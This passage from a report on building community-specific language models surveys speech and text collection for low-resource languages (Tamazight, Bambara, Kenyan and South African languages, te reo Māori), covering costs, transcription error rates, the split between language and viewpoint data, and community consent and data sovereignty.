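Preference panels collect some reasons for people's choices, but not many. Annotators explained 44 percent of their choices in Community Alignment, but they wrote in English about a chatbot's answers. In PRISM, a typical request was 13 words long, and the feedback on a conversation was 29 words long. By these averages, each participant wrote about 420 words in the conversation stage, and the 31 Muslim participants wrote roughly 13,000 in total. By comparison, the Twitter models of Democrats and Republicans were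 trained on about 100 million words per party.

Kirk and colleagues note that group deliberation can lead to different results from asking people one at a time, and cite Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI project. In that project, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model to follow the resulting rules. Participants could vote on one another's proposals but not debate them, so the project was closer to an open-ended poll than to a citizens' assembly. It also produced one set of rules for everyone, which is useful for a general chatbot but doesn't represent each community separately.

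### What it costs to add a group

PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which comes to £10.50 each. At that rate, surveying 100 members of a group would cost £1,050, and surveying 400 £4,200. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, so the same 70 minutes would cost between $33 and $105 per person. These sums leave out platform fees, translation and the researchers' time.

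Using existing text is far cheaper than asking people directly. The project that had GPT-4o turn forum comments into training examples spent about 40 cents per political subreddit. That figure doesn't include the work of building the archive, which Reddit's users and earlier researchers had already done. Communities with no archive don't have this cheaper option.

Finding the respondents may cost more than paying them. If a group makes up 0.7 percent of a panel, a builder has to screen about 14,300 people to find 100 members. At PRISM's rate, one minute of screening costs 15 pence per person, so screening them all would cost about £2,100, twice the cost of the interviews. For a group of one in 10,000, the builder would have to screen a million people, which would cost £150,000, and few panels are that large. Asking mosques or women's associations for introductions would be much cheaper, but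 it would miss women who have no contact with either.

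## Text and speech collected with communities

A community model needs text, not just survey percentages, before it can write a comment. Several projects create a corpus for people who have none by asking them to translate, read aloud or talk. Most of these projects aim to improve software for a language, such as translation or speech recognition, so they ask people for contributions that serve that purpose.

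### Awal's 66 translators

More than 40 million people speak Tamazight, also called Amazigh or Berber, mostly in North Africa. Morocco made it an official language in 2011 and Algeria in 2016, but there is still little of it online. In January 2024, three nonprofit organizations in Catalonia, where over 100,000 speakers live, launched a website to collect more. Öktem and Boudichat (2025) describe the website's first 18 months in *Awal* and are unusually frank about how little it collected.

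Volunteers use a website to translate sentences between Tamazight and languages such as Catalan, English or Moroccan Arabic. The site can load a random sentence from openly licensed texts and offer a machine translation for the volunteer to correct. Users earn points for every character, and a translation counts as validated once two other users approve it. Volunteers also record speech by reading sentences aloud on Common Voice, a Mozilla website that collects such recordings in well over 300 languages.

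| Awal by June 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered users | 286 |
| Users who contributed a translation | 66 |
| Translations | 6,421 |
| Validated translations | 2,182 |
| Hours of speech | 3 |
| Validated hours of speech | 2 |

A launch event in Barcelona collected more than 3,500 translated sentences and an hour of speech in one weekend, so that weekend probably produced over half of the translations. Catalonia's development agency and the city of Barcelona funded the research, but Öktem and Boudichat do not publish a total cost. They were still fine-tuning translation models on the data, so they had no improvement to report.

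The main obstacle was speakers' lack of confidence in their writing. Most never learned Tifinagh, the script that Morocco chose for Tamazight in 2003, and people at workshops often said that they "don't write correctly". Even those who regularly write to their families in Tamazight, using Latin letters, thought their writing wasn't good enough for the site. Most of the data came from academics, linguists and activists.

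People also disagreed about what counts as correct Tamazight. Many speakers in the diaspora don't know the standard Moroccan form, so the site let users label their dialect, but academics advised against labels because they consider the written language already unified. Speakers often mix in words from Arabic or the language of the country they live in, and finding Tamazight equivalents for them can take expert research. The publicity was mainly in Catalan, which limited its reach in Morocco, France and Belgium.

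Öktem and Boudichat conclude that the project should concentrate on academics and activists while helping everyone else learn to write. That makes sense for a translation corpus, but a builder who wanted to represent Tamazight speakers would get the views of language activists, who are probably not typical speakers. The family messages would be far more useful, because people wrote them to each other about their own lives. But they are private, so the builder would need permission from everyone in the chat.

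### Larger projects pay people to talk

People who are unsure how to spell their language can still contribute by speaking it. African Next Voices, a network of African universities and other organizations, recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. The grant equals about $240 per hour of speech, but the full cost was higher because the South African team also received a gift from Meta.

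*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan part, which covers Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. Respected local figures recruited the speakers, who recorded themselves on a phone app, either reading sentences or talking for up to 90 seconds about a question or picture. Many were uneasy about giving their ID and phone numbers, and some doubted the project's intentions. Speakers earned $16 per approved hour. The project set quotas for age and gender, but 64 percent of contributors had a college or other tertiary education and only 2.6 percent had stopped at primary school. The app also failed on older, cheaper phones, which excluded some potential contributors.

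Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) report in *Swivuriso* that the South African team recruited contributors through online campaigns, community outreach and universities. In three of the project's seven languages, nobody over 60 contributed. A project can reach people who have never posted anything online and still favour the young, educated and connected.

India has even larger collections. For *IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024), AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, recorded people in 145 districts. *Beyond English-Centric AI* (Radiya-Dixit and Bogen, 2024) describes how the lab set out to reach different groups. It worked with local organizations, collected some speech over ordinary telephone lines so that people without smartphones could take part, and paid participants according to daily wages in their district. Participants could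 refuse any task that made them uncomfortable. After a rural pilot, the team replaced a conversation about hailing a cab with one about arranging transport for cattle or grain.

Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand radio station that belongs to five Māori iwi (tribes), ran a campaign to record te reo Māori, the Māori language. About 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings in ten days, according to MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022). The station later won 13 million dollars in public funding for its language platform, according to a 2019 announcement published by Scoop. RNZ, New Zealand's public radio, says the funding runs for seven years from 2020.

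| Collection | People | Hours recorded | Hours with human-checked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, five languages | 4,677 | 3,005 | All read speech, 60–100% of the rest |
| South Africa, seven languages | About 2,350 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Mali, Bambara | 512 | 612 | 159 |
| India, 22 languages | 16,237 | 7,348 | 1,639 |
| New Zealand, te reo Māori campaign | About 2,500 | 310 | 310 |

### From a recording to training text

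A language model that learns from text can't use a recording until someone has transcribed it, and much of the collected speech has no transcript. *VAANI* (2026), another Indian collection, has 31,255 hours of audio, of which 2,043 are transcribed. Google's *WAXAL* (2026) includes about 11,760 hours of untranscribed African speech. Untranscribed audio can still help train a speech recognizer, but it adds nothing to a text corpus.

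*Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2025) describes the Malian part of African Next Voices, which recorded 612 hours of Bambara, a language with more than 15 million speakers. Software removed silences and inaudible parts, leaving 423 hours split into short segments. A speech recognizer transcribed each segment, and people corrected the transcripts for 159 hours. Another 212 hours have only the machine transcripts, and the remaining 52 hours are fragments of less than a second.

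Correcting machine transcripts of Bambara speech is slow because few Bambara speakers write the language. In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025), ten native speakers needed 36 hours for each hour of audio, or about 30 under ideal conditions. Professionals typically need three to six hours for English. All nine transcribers who answered a survey had been to university, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years. Using a better speech recognizer for the first draft later reduced the work to 17 hours per hour of audio.

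The usual measure of a recognizer's accuracy is its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words the speaker said. The rate can exceed 100 percent because a recognizer that outputs 22 wrong words for 10 spoken ones has S = 10 and I = 12.

| Language | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
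| Setswana | 223% | 13% | Fine-tuning on the South African recordings |
| Xitsonga | 190% | 12% | Fine-tuning on the South African recordings |
| Bambara | 45.5% | 28.6% | Fine-tuning on 98 hours of corrected speech |
| Te reo Māori | 27% | 10% | Training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, with a new type of model |

The rows aren't comparable with each other because the tests differ. Bambara recognition remains poor outside the project's own recordings. The top-ranked system in *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) got 47.5 percent of words wrong. Even a 13 percent error rate is high for a corpus of opinions. If errors fell at random, about three quarters of ten-word sentences would contain at least one, and a missing "not" reverses an opinion. Many errors, such as a wrong prefix, are harmless, but a builder can't tell which ones without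 checking.

More recordings reduce errors up to a point. In the South African tests, the error rate for isiXhosa fell from 40 percent with 50 hours of training speech to 26 percent with 150 hours and 24 percent with 250. For Tshivenda, the error rate stopped falling after 150 hours.

Transcription also depends on an agreed spelling. Bambara has an official one, so the Malian team could correct transcripts against a standard and a dictionary. Only about 3,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have an established writing system, and many of those have hardly any readers. If five transcribers spell a word in five ways, a model has to learn five rare words instead of one common one. The error rate also becomes unreliable, because it counts a reasonable spelling as a mistake whenever the reference transcript uses another. For a language with no writing system, linguists have to write down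 the sounds, which takes between 30 minutes and two hours per minute of speech, and the speakers may not be able to read the result.

A standard spelling can lead to transcription errors when pronunciation varies. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), Te Hiku's team describe an updated speech recognizer that handled changes of speaker better and had a lower error rate. But it no longer worked well for the many native speakers in the far north who pronounce the written "wh" as "h". It transcribed "whakamua" (forward) as "haka mua", which makes no sense. The station's language specialists held back the release until the team had fixed the problem, partly by adding about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variation. An outside company that looked only at the average error rate would probably have released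 it.

Rules for clean transcripts can also remove meaning. The Malian transcribers replaced French words with a tag unless the word was in the Bambara dictionary and the speaker used a Bambara pronunciation. In a sentence about somebody's "véhicule", for example, the tag could replace the only mention of the vehicle. This makes training simpler, but Diarra and colleagues acknowledge that it sacrifices realism. A community corpus could lose much more, because French was Mali's colonial language and speakers may well use French words for laws, parties and institutions.

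### Language data and viewpoint data

The builder of an ensemble most needs to distinguish language data, which show how people speak or write, from viewpoint data, which record what they believe and how they disagree. Translations are language data, since a volunteer who is shown the Catalan sentence "The ban protects women" on Awal's site will translate it whether or not she agrees. A model fine-tuned on thousands of such translations would learn to express the original writers' views in Tamazight.

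Reading aloud, the most common method, has the same limitation. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) lists 12 collections by style, and eight consist of read speech. Read speech has drawbacks even for speech recognition. Marivate and colleagues trained one recognizer on an older South African collection of read sentences and another on their own mixture of read and free speech. The first got 14 percent of words wrong on recordings from the older collection and 71 percent wrong on the new recordings. The second got 24 percent wrong on the new recordings and 29 percent wrong on the older ones.

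Spontaneous speech is closer to viewpoint data, but most of the prompts don't ask for views. Google's contributors described pictures. In Kenya, about 43 percent of the spontaneous speech was about agriculture and food, because farming advice is a likely use for the recognizer. Unprepared stories made up about 4 percent, or 100 hours. Some of the Indian speech comes from role-plays, such as one between a Kashmiri artisan and another local about industry's effect on handicrafts. Participants in a role-play may not believe what they say, even if they argue convincingly.

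A few parts of these collections come closer to what a community model would need. The Malian recordings include a "miscellaneous" category that covers social norms and beliefs, along with education, art and fashion. The South African set has roughly 250 hours on culture and society, and the team trained its prompt writers to ask for reasons (one example is a question about your favorite fruit "and why"). But the team told contributors to avoid sharing personal content. That protects them, since a voice can identify a person, but it also discourages the kind of speech that a community model would need.

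None of these projects set out to record how members of a community disagree, and few others seem to. Te Hiku's archive may come closest, with more than 30 years of broadcasts, including interviews, in which Māori speakers address other Māori. By contrast, the texts listed for a language model in the University of Waikato's *Maori LLM report* include the Bible, historical newspapers, parliamentary debates and English training examples put through Google Translate. The newspapers and debates contain many opinions, but not those of ordinary Māori speakers today.

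Language data are still useful to a builder. A working speech recognizer can turn interviews or call-in shows into text, so a community is no longer left out merely because the tools can't handle its language. Synthetic data can help with speech recognition too. Te Hiku added more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages, and Diarra and colleagues cite an estimate that synthetic voice data for some African languages cost less than 1 percent as much as human recordings. But synthetic speech would only be another stand-in for a community's own viewpoints.

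Recording real opinions needn't cost much more than recording descriptions of pictures. In the earlier experiments with Twitter communities, 10,000 short posts were often enough for a model to imitate a group. At 20 words per post, that is 200,000 words, or about 28 hours of speech at 120 words a minute. Four hundred people could record that much in about four minutes each. At the rates Kenya's project paid, $16 per hour for speech and $38 per hour for transcription (apparently per hour of audio), 28 hours would cost about $1,500. For Maasai and Somali speakers, the project also paid coordinators a little over $5 for each recruit who completed the work, which would add about $2,200 for 400 people. Travel, checking and software would raise the total, and transcription would take about 840 hours for a language like Bambara.

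This rough estimate suggests that the choice of questions matters more than the budget. Getting people to answer freely is a harder problem. Someone may not tell the respected community leader who recruited her and is holding the phone that she disagrees with most of her neighbors.

### Control and refusal

Some communities can supply a corpus but don't want outsiders to have it. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves, including recordings of their languages. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) explains that, for Māori, this principle means anyone who uses such data must meet Māori standards and laws.

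Te Hiku releases its tools under a kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that contributors keep ownership of their recordings and that the licence forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. After the recording campaign, the community had to work to keep companies away from the data. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), Māori argued that sharing the data would invite businesses with no connection to the language to shape its future.

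With a gift from Google, the University of Waikato built a synthetic Māori voice by recording one woman reading thousands of sentences. IEEE Spectrum's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that Te Taka Keegan, who leads the work, decided not to publish the model. Keegan is discussing guardianship with the woman's three iwi, and a local company has donated a year of hosting and computing power.

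Supporters of open collection also have a good argument, because researchers in poorer countries often can't get restricted datasets. Marivate and colleagues make this point, and they published their own data under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use it, even commercially. Open collections can also be combined. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a speech recognizer for more than 1,600 languages and credits African Next Voices and Common Voice among the efforts behind its data. If every community negotiated separately, speakers of most small languages would probably wait much longer for such tools.

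But an open licence is hard to take back, and it doesn't determine who benefits. The Kenyan and South African teams added statements against misuse such as surveillance or voice cloning. It isn't clear how they could enforce these, because the licence permits use for any purpose. Marivate and colleagues have doubts about their own choice and discuss two alternatives. The Nwulite Obodo licence sets different terms for users outside Africa and other developing countries, so that they share the benefits. The Esethu licence puts the revenue into new data and local jobs.

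Contributors who are paid and credited may still have no control over how their recordings are used. A Kenyan farmer who earned $16 for describing her crops agreed to help build speech technology, and a builder who used her recording to represent "the Kikuyu view" would be using it for a different purpose. Many contributors don't even get credit. *Local AI Research Groups are Preserving Non-English Languages in the Digital Age* (Radiya-Dixit, 2024) cites a survey in which only 33 percent of researchers working on less-resourced languages consistently received credit for their work on datasets or models.

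Wide, open collection is easier to justify for language data than for viewpoint data. A sentence about maize reveals little about the speaker, and many people benefit if software works in her language. An opinion about a face-covering ban could expose a woman to harassment if someone recognized her voice or her story. It would also let the ensemble generate opinions in her community's name, possibly for years after its members had changed their minds. Builders should therefore ask for specific consent to use viewpoint data this way and let the community withdraw.

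The ensemble's design makes this easier than it would be with one large model. The main model reads only the community models' comments, so a community could keep its corpus and model on its own server, choose which questions to answer, and switch the model off later. The comments could still repeat private sentences from a small corpus.

Leaving the decision to the community works best when the community has an accepted way of deciding. Māori iwi have one, but Portuguese women who wear the niqab do not. A mosque committee might refuse on their behalf when some of them would like to be heard, or agree when most would rather be left alone. A builder should therefore at least get each woman's own consent and, if only a few volunteer, label the result as the views of those volunteers.

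Some communities will refuse to contribute at all. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) notes that communities may decline to share data or may put sovereignty before participation. A builder who respects a refusal shouldn't train a model on outsiders' descriptions of the community, because the model would then represent the community against its wishes, and less accurately than if it had contributed. The builder can give the refusal as the reason for the community's absence in the published list of missing communities.

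### A proposal for small offline models

In *Towards Model as a Library*, Fendji (2026) proposes software that would fill in forms by voice, in any language and without an internet connection. Communities would supply the model's vocabulary themselves. Fendji has not built a working version.

For each word that the software needs, such as the name of a crop, speakers would make about five to ten recordings. A fixed model, B, turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists becomes the word's prototype, p. When someone answers a question, the software compares the new recording, x, with every prototype:

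answer = the word with the highest cos(B(x), p), if that value is at least τ

The cosine, cos, measures how similar two lists are, and its highest value is 1. If no prototype reaches the threshold τ, the software rejects the recording. Adding a word takes no retraining, so a field worker could do it in minutes. Nobody would have to spell anything, which avoids the problem that most of Awal's volunteers could not overcome.

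Fendji estimates from published figures for similar models that the software would take up at most about 200 kilobytes and respond within 20 to 60 milliseconds on an Android phone. These figures don't measure how accurately it would recognize speech in a noisy market. The software can mistake one word for another, though it can't invent an answer, and Fendji hasn't worked out how it would handle spoken numbers of several digits.

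Such a model could never be a community model, because it can't answer an open question or write a comment, but it might help with surveys. Fendji suggests converting existing digital forms with fixed answers into spoken ones, so that people who can't read could complete them alone. A builder could use a spoken form to ask offline villagers whether they support a law.

Fendji leaves open who should govern the vocabulary, including who decides what a word means when dialects differ. That decision could change a survey's result. For example, if the recording for "yes" is a word that some speakers use only to show they are listening, the form will record their acknowledgment as support.
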